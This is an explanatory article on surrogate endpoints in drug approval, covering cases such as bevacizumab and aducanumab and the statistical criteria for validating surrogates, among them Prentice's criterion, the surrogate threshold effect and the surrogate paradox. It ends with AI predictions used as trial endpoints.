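Bevacizumab (Avastin) starves tumours by blocking the growth of blood vessels. In 2008 the FDA granted it accelerated approval for breast cancer that had spread, because it lengthened progression-free survival, though it had not lengthened overall survival. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count four confirmatory trials, none of which showed that women on the drug lived longer. In late 2010 the FDA announced it would seek to withdraw the breast cancer approval. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, and that approval stayed in place through public hearings until late 2011.

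Part of the problem was that progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). Kaltenboeck and colleagues add that more women died from the treatment itself, which offset any benefit the drug had against the tumour.

Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed, including insurers, drug companies and patient groups, described bevacizumab as an example of the system working. The FDA approved the drug provisionally because it expected a benefit, and withdrew the approval after trials failed to show one. But by then, women had been taking a toxic drug for more than three years.

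A contested withdrawal can take much longer. The FDA took 30 months to remove Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, after proposing it. The agency first used its new powers to withdraw Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, which took seven months and ended in February 2024. In Pepaxto's confirmatory trial, patients taking it had a higher risk of death than those taking the comparison drug.

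Lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) shows the procedure in its current form. The FDA approved it in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy, based on how often tumours shrank and how long they stayed smaller. The supporting study had no comparison group. A first confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival, and the approval stood. The second, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 patients to one of three treatments. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, gives the results:

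| Treatment | Patients | Median survival | Severe treatment-related side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lurbinectedin alone | 240 | 8.7 months | 35% |
| Lower dose of lurbinectedin plus irinotecan | 242 | 10.9 months | 62.6% |
| Standard chemotherapy | 242 | 10.7 months | 64.4% |

The company announced the failure on 12 June 2026 and later said it would ask the FDA to remove this use from the label. The withdrawal took effect on 30 September, more than six years after the approval. Lurbinectedin was easier to tolerate than chemotherapy, which some patients might value, but the FDA had approved it expecting more than better tolerability. It remains approved as a maintenance treatment in combination with another drug, based on a separate trial.

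### Aducanumab

Aducanumab (Aduhelm) clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer, Biogen, first sought traditional approval based on the drug's clinical results, and the FDA's outside advisers voted against it. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which it granted in June 2021 because the drug reduced amyloid, an effect the agency judged reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

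Accelerated approval exists for drugs whose effect on patients nobody has yet had time to measure. Biogen had already measured aducanumab's effect, and the FDA's advisers found the evidence unconvincing. The FDA was therefore using the marker to get around disappointing evidence about the outcome.

The evidence for the marker was weak too. The Institute for Progress points out that large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow cognitive decline. The FDA's own statisticians found no association between changes in amyloid and clinical outcomes in aducanumab's pivotal trials, according to *Confirming Hope*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

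Three of the advisers resigned over the approval. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, declined to pay for it outside approved studies. A congressional investigation later criticised both the scientific rationale and the approval process. In January 2024 Biogen, citing business priorities, discontinued aducanumab and stopped the confirmatory trial, so that trial will never establish whether the drug helped patients. The FDA recorded the withdrawal that November.

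A second amyloid drug, lecanemab, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and traditional approval six months later, after a large randomised trial verified a clinical benefit. According to IntuitionLabs, that trial was substantially complete before the accelerated approval, so patients and doctors relied on the marker for only months. Lecanemab's success makes amyloid a more plausible surrogate than it looked in 2021, but it cannot show that aducanumab worked.

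### What became of the cancer approvals

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, and the FDA grants each one for a particular use of a drug. *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval*, a cohort study published in *JAMA* in April 2024, followed 46 such uses approved between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%, as The ASCO Post's *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years* reports). They had not shown either for 19, and seven had no results yet. About half of the 39 uses with results had a demonstrated benefit, close to the share among the heart treatments that had improved their marker.

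The regulatory results look better than the clinical ones. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), which covers the same study, reports that after a median of 6.3 years, 22% of uses had been withdrawn and 15% were still in trials. That makes ten withdrawn, seven pending and 29 converted to traditional approval. Even if all ten withdrawn uses were among the 19 with no demonstrated benefit, the other nine kept their approval.

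They could do so because a confirmatory trial may itself measure a surrogate. The *JAMA* study also examined 48 conversions, 29 of which (60%) relied on surrogate measures, most often progression-free survival. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, which covered 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, found that for 61% of them every confirmatory trial had a surrogate as its main endpoint. Relying on a surrogate again is defensible when the second marker is better established than the first, or when a longer effect on the same marker is more convincing, as with HIV. Because confirmatory trials may measure only surrogates, some of the 19 drugs may help patients in ways their trials were not designed to detect.

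Earlier counts mostly recorded FDA decisions rather than patient outcomes. An FDA review of 93 cancer uses granted accelerated approval up to May 2017 found that 55% had been converted to regular approval and only 5% had been withdrawn. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, found that 15 of 66 uses approved since 2009, or 23%, had been withdrawn. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* also found that 23% had been withdrawn among approvals from 1992 to 2022, but it counted only the 133 that the FDA had already converted or withdrawn.

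Survival evidence is also missing for drugs approved by routes other than accelerated approval. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* examined 392 cancer drug approvals by any route between 2006 and 2023. In 32% of cases the drug had lengthened survival, in 28% it had been tested and had not, and in 33% it had never been tested for survival. The remaining 7% were off the market.

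The sources disagree about whether conversion is getting faster. AACR reports that over the *JAMA* study's five years of approvals, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which both times fell between 1992–2013 and 2014–2024, conversion from 4.3 years to 2.3 and withdrawal from 9.5 to 3.2. Part of the drop in that analysis may come from the absence of slow cases that are still pending. A drug approved in 2022 can appear in such an average by 2024 only if the FDA resolved its case within two years.

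The FDA has become more willing to withdraw approvals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer withdrawals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. A long wait for full approval is also a weak sign that a drug may not lengthen survival. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, drugs that lengthened survival received full approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 for the others.

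Outside cancer, the FDA upgraded Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, to traditional approval even though the therapy had missed the main endpoint of its confirmatory trial. The agency also extended accelerated approval to patients who could no longer walk, but removed that extension in January 2026 after reports of deaths from liver failure.

### Bodies that decide on payment

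A regulator decides whether a company may sell a drug, and an insurer or health service then decides whether to pay for it. The second decision usually comes later, but often still before survival data are available. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* looked at cancer drugs with US accelerated approval that had also gone through the European Medicines Agency and NICE, which advises England's health service on what to fund. Survival data became available for only four drug uses between the European decision and NICE's review, and were still missing for 43 of 52.

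Germany's IQWiG, which assesses whether new drugs are better than existing ones, set numerical limits in a 2011 report on cancer endpoints. The limits apply to the correlation across trials between effects on the marker and effects on the outcome, where 1 is perfect agreement. IQWiG accepts the marker as valid if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, and rejects it if the upper end is 0.7 or less. Otherwise, a drug can still succeed if its effect on the marker exceeds the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect that predicts a benefit on the outcome. A high correlation from a handful of small trials will not pass, because its confidence interval will be too wide. NICE sets no cut-off, but it asks for evidence, preferably from randomised trials, that the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome. It also expects companies to include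 the remaining uncertainty in their estimates of cost-effectiveness.

Payers can also negotiate a lower price, or pay only for patients who join a study, as Medicare did with aducanumab. The National Organization for Rare Disorders, an American patient group, objected in 2025 to insurers that delay coverage of these drugs for up to 18 months. It argued that accelerated approval "did not create a different standard for drug approval". The group is right about the law, but insurers are paying for longer or better lives, and these drugs have so far met the standard only on a marker.

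### How far to rely on markers

Naci and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2021 that surrogates should be a last resort, and the evidence for many accepted markers supports their caution. Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of surrogates that companies may use. It now has more than 200 entries, and FAS complains that it gives no evidence for any of them, yet companies treat a listing as an endorsement. FAS cites a review of 15 FDA validation studies of cancer markers, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival. Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. The review found no published meta-analysis linking effects on the marker to patient outcomes for 22 of them, and only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations.

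FAS wants the FDA to publish its evidence, re-examine the listed markers every year and drop those that fail. It expects little help from companies, which have no commercial reason to show that a drug's marker was worthless once the drug is on sale.

Defenders of surrogates argue that waiting harms patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* found that of 178,708 Medicare patients who received such drugs early, 80% took them for uses that later converted to traditional approval and 17% for uses later withdrawn. Many of those conversions rested on another surrogate, so the 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. The share of patients taking drugs for uses later withdrawn had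 also risen, to 26% in 2020.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also argues that companies never develop some drugs because patents run during trials, so long trials discourage investment. It cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA based 92% of approvals for blood cancers on surrogates, compared with 53% for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. The institute accepts that more investment helps patients only if the marker is a good one, and describes aducanumab as a years-long detour for Alzheimer's research.

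Both camps therefore want weak markers re-tested. Where no good marker exists, Naci and colleagues would generally wait for the clinical outcome, while Institute for Progress would spend public money on building a better marker. Building one is slow. In 2013, researchers began assembling the case for bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. They used trials that others had already completed, but the FDA did not qualify the marker until 19 December 2025. Qualification covers a specific context of use, and a future drug could still improve bone density without preventing fractures, as fluoride did.

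## Statistical criteria for a valid surrogate

IQWiG's correlation limits and the surrogate threshold effect come from statistical work that began in earnest in the late 1980s. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, recall that AIDS put researchers under pressure to evaluate drugs faster, which drew attention to the lack of a formal definition of a surrogate. Statisticians have since proposed several criteria. Applying one usually requires past trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, which researchers use to judge whether a future trial could measure the marker alone.

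In the formulas below, Z is the treatment (1 for the new drug, 0 for the comparison), S is the marker and Y is the outcome that matters to patients.

### Why correlation among patients is not enough

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, quotes an earlier definition that only requires a surrogate to be "sufficiently well correlated" with the endpoint of interest. A hypothetical example shows why this is too weak. Untreated patients live exactly as many months as their reading on a blood marker. A new drug raises every patient's reading by 10 points, but it is toxic, and treated patients live 20 months less than their new reading suggests. A patient who would have had a reading of 50 and lived 50 months now has a reading of 60 and lives 40 months. The marker correlates perfectly with survival within each arm, but the drug shortens every patient's life by 10 months.

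A correlation among patients compares different people on the same treatment, but to judge the drug, researchers need to know what happens to the same people with and without it. Patients with good readings may also be healthier in ways that the drug does not affect. If so, raising a sicker patient's reading will not make that patient healthier.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice proposed that a surrogate should give a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome at all. If a drug leaves the marker unchanged, it should leave the outcome unchanged too, and if it changes the marker, it should change the outcome. Statisticians usually turn this into four conditions:

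- the treatment affects the outcome;
- the treatment affects the marker;
- the marker predicts the outcome;
- given the marker, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment.

The last condition does most of the work. Its formula is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

which means that patients with the same marker value face the same risk whichever treatment they received. The overall risk in an arm is the risk at each marker value, weighted by how many patients have that value:

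P(Y | Z) = Σ P(Y | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the risk at each marker value is the same in both arms, the arms can differ in outcome only because they differ in the marker. Prentice's own version applies the same logic to death rates over time, using the patient's whole marker history.

This is a strict requirement. If the marker is the disappearance of a tumour, then patients whose tumours disappeared must die at the same rate on either drug, and so must patients whose tumours did not. A drug with lethal side effects breaks the condition. So does a drug that often shrinks tumours without eliminating them, because patients whose tumours remain will live longer on that drug than on the other. Prentice also considers using the diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis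 almost never die of breast cancer, but broadening it makes it harder to ensure that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they were screened.

Whether the condition holds also depends on the treatments being compared. Smoking history might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes, but it would be useless in a trial of a drug meant to prevent lung cancer, since the drug would work without changing how much people smoke.

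Buyse and Molenberghs test the conditions on a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, which causes gradual loss of sight. The outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. The table gives the share of patients who had lost at least three lines after a year.

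| | Placebo | Interferon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had lost two lines at six months | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Had not lost two lines at six months | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| All patients | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |

Interferon made patients worse at both six months and a year, and early loss strongly predicted later loss, which meets the first three conditions. The marker also seems to meet the fourth, because adjusting for it reduced the odds ratio between treatment and outcome from 1.93 to 1.44, which was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.34).

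However, a non-significant result in 190 patients is poor evidence that no difference exists. Testing the fourth condition can reveal a bad surrogate, if a clear treatment effect remains after adjustment, but it cannot show that a surrogate is good. A surrogate is also more likely to pass this test in a small trial than in a large one, because the small trial is less likely to detect a remaining effect.

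Another problem is that a treatment can change a marker with more than two levels without changing the outcome rate, even when the fourth condition holds. Buyse and Molenberghs show this with artificial data. The outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at the low, middle and high levels of the marker in both arms, so the fourth condition holds exactly. The treatment clearly changes the marker by moving patients from the middle level to the low and high levels, but 280 of 500 patients have the outcome in each arm.

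### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the marker accounts for, instead of testing whether it accounts for all of it:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect adjusted for the marker ÷ unadjusted effect)

A marker that met Prentice's fourth condition would score 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a marker only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its score is above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

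They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9% of men on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 8.8% on placebo. In a logistic regression, the treatment effect was −0.261, and it fell to −0.131 when the model included each man's cholesterol level after a year. Cholesterol thus explained about half of the effect, but the confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The data were enough to show that cholesterol explained some of the benefit, but not how much.

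A large trial may not solve this, because the precision depends on how clearly the treatment affected the outcome. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance of a convincing result for a marker that explains the whole effect. The figures below assume a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, which is about what they found in the cholesterol trial.

| Treatment effect on outcome, in standard errors | Chance of showing that the marker explains at least half | Chance of showing that it explains at least three-quarters |
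| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 92% | 25% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 8 | 100% | 73% |

A trial that barely reaches statistical significance has an effect of about two standard errors. Buyse and Molenberghs note that effects large enough to validate a marker are rare, and that researchers who could measure the effect on the outcome so precisely would hardly need a surrogate. In the eye trial, the proportion explained was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75.

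Values below 0 or above 1 look like mistakes, since a proportion should lie between them, but they can also be correct. When marker and outcome are both measured on a continuous scale, the formula becomes

proportion explained = (k × effect on marker) ÷ effect on outcome

where k is the difference in outcome that goes with one extra point on the marker among patients in the same arm. Take k = 1. A drug raises the marker by 10 points, which should bring a gain of 10, but a side effect takes away 6, leaving a gain of 4. The proportion explained is 10 ÷ 4, or 250%. Another drug lowers the marker by 2 points but helps patients by 6 through a different route, and also ends with a gain of 4. Its proportion explained is −2 ÷ 4, or −50%. The measure is therefore not really a proportion. A value above 100% may look like proof of an excellent marker when it is a sign that the drug does harm the marker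 misses.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

Buyse and Molenberghs argued that the proportion explained mixes up two things that researchers should measure separately. One is the individual-level association, which is how closely the marker and outcome are related among patients on the same treatment. The other is the relation between the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome. For a single trial, they measured this relation by the relative effect, which is the effect on the outcome divided by the effect on the marker.

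In the eye trial, patients who had lost two lines of vision at six months had 18.5 times the odds of losing three lines at a year, after adjusting for treatment (interval 8.9 to 38.8). The relative effect was 0.94, meaning that interferon had nearly the same effect on both measures, but the interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The trial established that early loss of sight strongly predicts later loss in individual patients, but it could not establish how well a drug's effect at six months predicts its effect at a year.

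Even a precise relative effect comes from one drug in one trial. To use it for the next drug, researchers have to assume that the ratio stays the same, and a single trial cannot test that. In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues therefore extended the method to many trials. For patient j in trial i, the model is

S_ij = m_i + a_i Z_ij + e_ij

Y_ij = n_i + b_i Z_ij + f_ij

Here m_i and n_i are the averages in the comparison arm, a_i and b_i are the treatment's effects on marker and outcome in that trial, and e_ij and f_ij are what is left over for each patient. The two levels of association each get an R², a number from 0 to 1:

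R²(individual) = squared correlation between e_ij and f_ij

R²(trial) = share of the variation in b_i across trials that a_i predicts

The full model also uses m_i to predict b_i. Doctors need a high individual-level R² to predict a patient's outcome from the marker, while regulators need a high trial-level R² to approve a drug based on its effect on the marker. In lecture slides, Burzykowski calls a surrogate valid at the trial level when the trial-level R² is close to 1. One R² can be high while the other is low. In the invented example of the toxic drug, the individual-level R² is exactly 1, but if other drugs raise the same marker without the toxicity, a drug's effect on the marker will not reliably predict its effect on survival.

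The method needs many trials, or at least many separate centres or countries within trials. Its results apply only to the kinds of treatment in the sample. Torcetrapib and aliskiren belonged to classes that earlier trials had not tested, so a high R² from older drugs would have been weak evidence about either.

### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² of 0.8 sounds good, but it does not tell a regulator how large an effect on the marker is large enough. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed an alternative that does. Researchers fit a line that predicts the effect on the outcome from the effect on the marker, and draw a prediction interval around it. The surrogate threshold effect is the point where the lower edge of that interval crosses zero:

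predicted b at threshold − margin of error at threshold = 0

Here are five invented trials, where positive numbers are good:

| Trial | Effect on marker | Effect on outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |

The best-fitting line is b = 0.6a − 0.6, and the trial-level R² is 0.8. A sixth drug that improves the marker by 6 points has a predicted benefit of 3, but the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8, so the drug might still do harm. The lower end of the interval reaches zero when the effect on the marker is about 7.5 points, so only a drug with a larger effect can be predicted to help with 95% confidence. If an unlimited number of trials had given the same line and the same scatter, this threshold would fall only to about 4.6, because drugs with equal effects on the marker would still differ in their benefits.

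The correlation in these five trials is 0.89, above IQWiG's limit of 0.85, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.99. Under IQWiG's rules, this result is not enough to accept or reject the marker, so the decision would depend on the threshold instead. (This calculation treats each trial's effects as exact, but they are estimates, and allowing for their errors usually makes the prediction less certain.) Sometimes the threshold is larger than the effect any drug has achieved, and then the marker is useless for approval however well it correlates.

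### Principal surrogacy

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin objected to the comparison that Prentice's fourth condition relies on. Investigators randomise patients to a treatment, but not to a marker value. Suppose that only robust patients reach a good marker value on placebo, while frail patients can also reach it on the drug. Comparing patients with good marker values across the two arms would then compare robust people with a mixture of robust and frail ones. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* likewise notes that adjusting for the marker in an analysis is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment.

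In Frangakis and Rubin's solution, each patient has two potential marker values, S(1) with the drug and S(0) without it, and two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). They sort patients into groups, called principal strata, by the pair of marker values. If the marker is either good or bad, there are four groups: patients whose marker is good either way, bad either way, improved by the drug, or worsened by it. The treatment cannot change a patient's group, so comparing treatments within a group is fair.

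One of their two requirements for a valid surrogate, as *Informed decision‐making* explains, is causal necessity, meaning that the drug can affect the outcome only if it affects the marker. On average, then, patients whose marker stays the same should have no change in outcome:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0)] = 0

Researchers cannot observe which group a patient is in, because each patient takes either the drug or the placebo. They have to estimate the missing marker value from other information, such as measurements taken before treatment, and they cannot fully check those estimates. This is easier in some vaccine trials, where participants have never been exposed to the pathogen. They make no antibodies to it on placebo, so S(0) is known for everyone.

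Causal necessity is also different from usefulness. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites counterexamples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim in which one marker reliably predicts the treatment's effect but fails the principal surrogacy criterion, and another passes the criterion but is useless as a predictor.

### The surrogate paradox in 100 patients

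Chen, Geng and Jia gave the surrogate paradox its name in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). They showed that it can occur even with markers that meet the established definitions. Imagine a trial with 100 patients in each arm, where both arms contain the same mix of people:

| Patients | Marker without drug → with drug | Outcome without drug → with drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | bad → good | good → bad |
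| 20 | good → bad | good → bad |
| 25 | good → good | good → good |
| 25 | bad → bad | bad → bad |

Adding these up gives the results that the investigators would see if they measured everything:

| | Placebo arm | Drug arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good marker | 45 | 55 |
| Good outcome | 75 | 25 |
| Good outcomes among patients with a good marker | 45 of 45 (100%) | 25 of 55 (45%) |
| Good outcomes among patients with a bad marker | 30 of 55 (55%) | 0 of 45 (0%) |

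The drug raises the number of patients with a good marker from 45 to 55. In both arms, patients with a good marker do much better than patients with a bad one. Investigators who looked only at those two facts would recommend the drug, even though it harms 50 patients in every 100 and helps none.

Prentice's fourth condition would expose the problem, because patients with a good marker do far worse on the drug than on placebo. The proportion explained would also expose it. The drug lowers the share of good outcomes by 50 percentage points overall and by 54.5 points at each level of the marker, so the proportion is about −9%. But both tests need outcomes for patients on this drug, which a trial that relies on a surrogate does not have. Causal necessity would not expose the problem, because it restricts which patients the drug can affect but not whether it helps or harms them. The 50 patients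 whose marker stays the same have no change in outcome, as the criterion requires.

These numbers are possible even if the drug acts only through the marker, though a toxic side effect is the natural explanation. Perhaps a good marker harms the 30 patients in the first row and benefits the other 70. Switching the marker from bad to good in all 100 would then produce a net gain of 40, so a good marker causes better outcomes on average. But the drug improves the marker only in patients harmed by a good marker, and worsens it in 20 who benefit from one.

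Chen and colleagues built a similar example around drugs for irregular heartbeat, which Yin and colleagues reproduce. The figures are invented, and the drug acts only through the heart rhythm. The patients are of two kinds that doctors cannot tell apart:

| | 30% of patients | 70% of patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good rhythm without drug | 98% | 2% |
| Good rhythm with drug | 79% | 99% |
| Good outcome if rhythm is bad | 0% | 98% |
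| Good outcome if rhythm is good | 98% | 99% |

The drug lowers the share of patients with good outcomes by 5 percentage points, even though it raises the share with a good rhythm by 62 points. Giving everyone a good rhythm instead of a bad one would raise the share of good outcomes by 30 points, so multiplying the two effects would predict a gain of about 19 points from the drug. The prediction is wrong because nearly all of the improvement in rhythm goes to patients who would have done well anyway, while the drug damages the rhythm of some patients who need a good rhythm to do well.

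### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Tyler VanderWeele set out the ways in which the paradox can arise in 2013. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists them as questions to ask about a proposed surrogate:

- Might the treatment harm patients by a route that does not pass through the marker?
- Might marker and outcome go together only because something else affects both?
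- Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those in whom the marker affects the outcome?

If the answer to each question is "probably not", the surrogate is more trustworthy, though the answers depend on judgement and knowledge of the disease. The toxic drug fails on the first question, and the heart rhythm example on the third.

A formal set of sufficient conditions appears in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), which takes them from a 2024 paper by Parast and colleagues. Together they guarantee that a drug that improves the marker does not worsen the outcome:

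- within each arm, patients with a better marker have a better chance of a good outcome;
- for every possible level of the marker, at least as many patients exceed that level on the drug as on the comparison treatment;
- at every marker value, patients on the drug do at least as well as patients on the comparison treatment.

The 100-patient example meets the first two conditions and fails the third. The second condition requires more than a better average marker, because a drug can raise the average and still leave fewer patients doing well. In a different example, suppose that 20%, 70% and 80% of patients do well at marker levels of 0, 1 and 2. Without a drug, all 100 patients are at level 1 and 70 do well. The drug moves 40 of them down to level 0 and 60 up to level 2. The average marker rises from 1 to 1.2, but only 56 patients do well. Prentice's fourth condition holds here because the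 outcome depends only on the marker, yet someone judging the drug by the average marker would wrongly conclude that it helps.

The third condition is the hardest to verify because it concerns outcomes on the new drug. Chen and colleagues proposed conditions on the hidden factors that affect both the marker and the outcome. In the heart rhythm example, it would be enough if the drug didn't worsen the rhythm in either kind of patient and a good rhythm didn't harm either kind. Nobody can check this directly when the factor is hidden.

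Yin and colleagues looked for a condition that researchers could check without outcomes on the new drug. They assume that the drug acts only through a marker that is either good or bad, and that earlier research has established the marker's average causal effect on the outcome. The paradox is impossible if that effect is larger than the smaller of these two quantities:

2 × P(good marker and good outcome on old treatment) + P(bad marker and bad outcome on old treatment)

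P(bad marker on new drug) + P(good marker and good outcome on old treatment)

For the 100 patients, the first comes to 2 × 0.45 + 0.25 = 1.15 and the second to 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Switching the marker from bad to good would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by more than 90 percentage points. If the drug acts only through the marker, as in the second explanation above, the true figure is 40. By the same mathematics, the worst result compatible with the data is a loss of 50 points, which is what happens in the example. The required effect would be much smaller for a drug that gave 90% of patients a good marker. If 20% of patients on the old treatment had both a good marker and a good outcome, and 70% had neither, the marker's effect would need to exceed only 30 points.

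Yin and colleagues also prove that their condition is nearly necessary. If it fails, some hidden mix of patients would fit the same data and produce the paradox. A modest effect on a marker therefore proves little about the effect on the outcome, even when the marker is known to cause that outcome.

These results concern averages, which can hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes treatments that harm some patients by a route other than the marker, even though the treatments worsen nobody's marker and improving the marker harms nobody. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), the 2017 paper also sets limits on how many such patients there could be.

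### Markers that work for some patients and not others

A marker can be a good surrogate in one group of patients and a poor one in another, and an overall R² will average the two. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) cites oncology studies in which the relation between marker and outcome differed between molecular subtypes of a cancer. Li and Wei's method splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through the marker and a part that does not, and looks for subgroups in which the split differs. In their software, a language model helps researchers choose variables and write code for this analysis, while established statistical methods produce the estimates. On an HIV trial, the software gave results consistent with an analysis guided by experts.

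Subgroups also matter when researchers combine several markers into one. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, show that matching the average effect on the outcome is too easy a target. Under mild assumptions, researchers can multiply any single marker that the treatment changes by some number and make its average effect equal the effect on the outcome. If a drug raises a marker by 5 points and extends life by 10 months, doubling the marker gives a perfect match, whatever the marker is. Margueritte and colleagues instead look for a combination whose effect matches the effect on the outcome in each kind of patient:

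minimise the average over patient types x of [effect on outcome in x − effect on combined marker in x]²

In their experiments, one of their two methods consistently predicted the effect on the outcome better than established methods did. It still relies on a version of Prentice's fourth condition, so a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome can make it fail. They also explain that even infinitely many randomised trials could not show how strongly a drug's effect on a person's marker correlates with its effect on that person's outcome, because nobody ever observes the same patient both with and without the treatment.

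### AI predictions as trial endpoints

Some researchers now use the output of an AI model as the marker. The model might read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and predict the patient's risk of heart failure years ahead. A trial could then compare predicted risks after a few months instead of waiting for patients to fall ill. The FDA has already accepted an AI tool for scoring liver biopsies in trials of a fatty liver disease. That case is easier because the tool automates a measurement that pathologists already made, whereas a prediction of future heart failure is a new surrogate that has to be validated.

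In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) examine when such predictions give the right answer. They train a model on untreated patients, then apply it to one ECG taken before treatment and another taken after. Both predictions are for the same future date, so if the ECGs are two years apart, the model might predict seven years ahead from the first and five years ahead from the second. The average difference between the predictions is the estimated treatment effect, so each patient serves as their own control.

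The method requires, among other things, that the relation between ECG and heart failure be the same in treated patients as in the untreated patients who supplied the training data. This is Prentice's fourth condition adapted to measurements over time. Dean and colleagues stress that this is a much stronger requirement than predictive accuracy, and that nobody can test it without outcomes from treated patients. An ECG may provide a lot of information about a heart without showing the damage a particular drug does.

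They demonstrated this in a simulation. Two hidden processes determined the outcome equally, and the treatment changed only one of them. The researchers then varied how well the model's inputs captured each process. These are the results for the simpler of their two simulated settings, where the true treatment effect works out at about 0.66:

| Process the treatment changed | Other process | Share of outcome variation the model explained | Error in estimated effect |
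| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captured poorly | Captured perfectly | 0.514 | −0.529 |
| Captured perfectly | Captured poorly | 0.515 | −0.010 |
| Captured fairly well | Captured perfectly | 0.807 | −0.217 |
| Captured perfectly | Captured fairly well | 0.807 | −0.010 |

The models in the top two rows predict the outcome equally well, but one misses about four-fifths of the treatment effect and the other estimates it almost exactly. The model in the third row predicts the outcome much better than the one in the second row but is a much worse surrogate.

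Dean and colleagues correct the error by collecting true outcomes for a small share of the treated patients. They measure how far off the model's predictions are in that group and in a separate group of untreated patients, then adjust the estimated effect by the difference. With true outcomes for 5% of patients, the error in the table's worst case shrank from −0.529 to 0.027. The confidence interval was also about 30% narrower than one based on the true outcomes alone, so the flawed predictions still added information.

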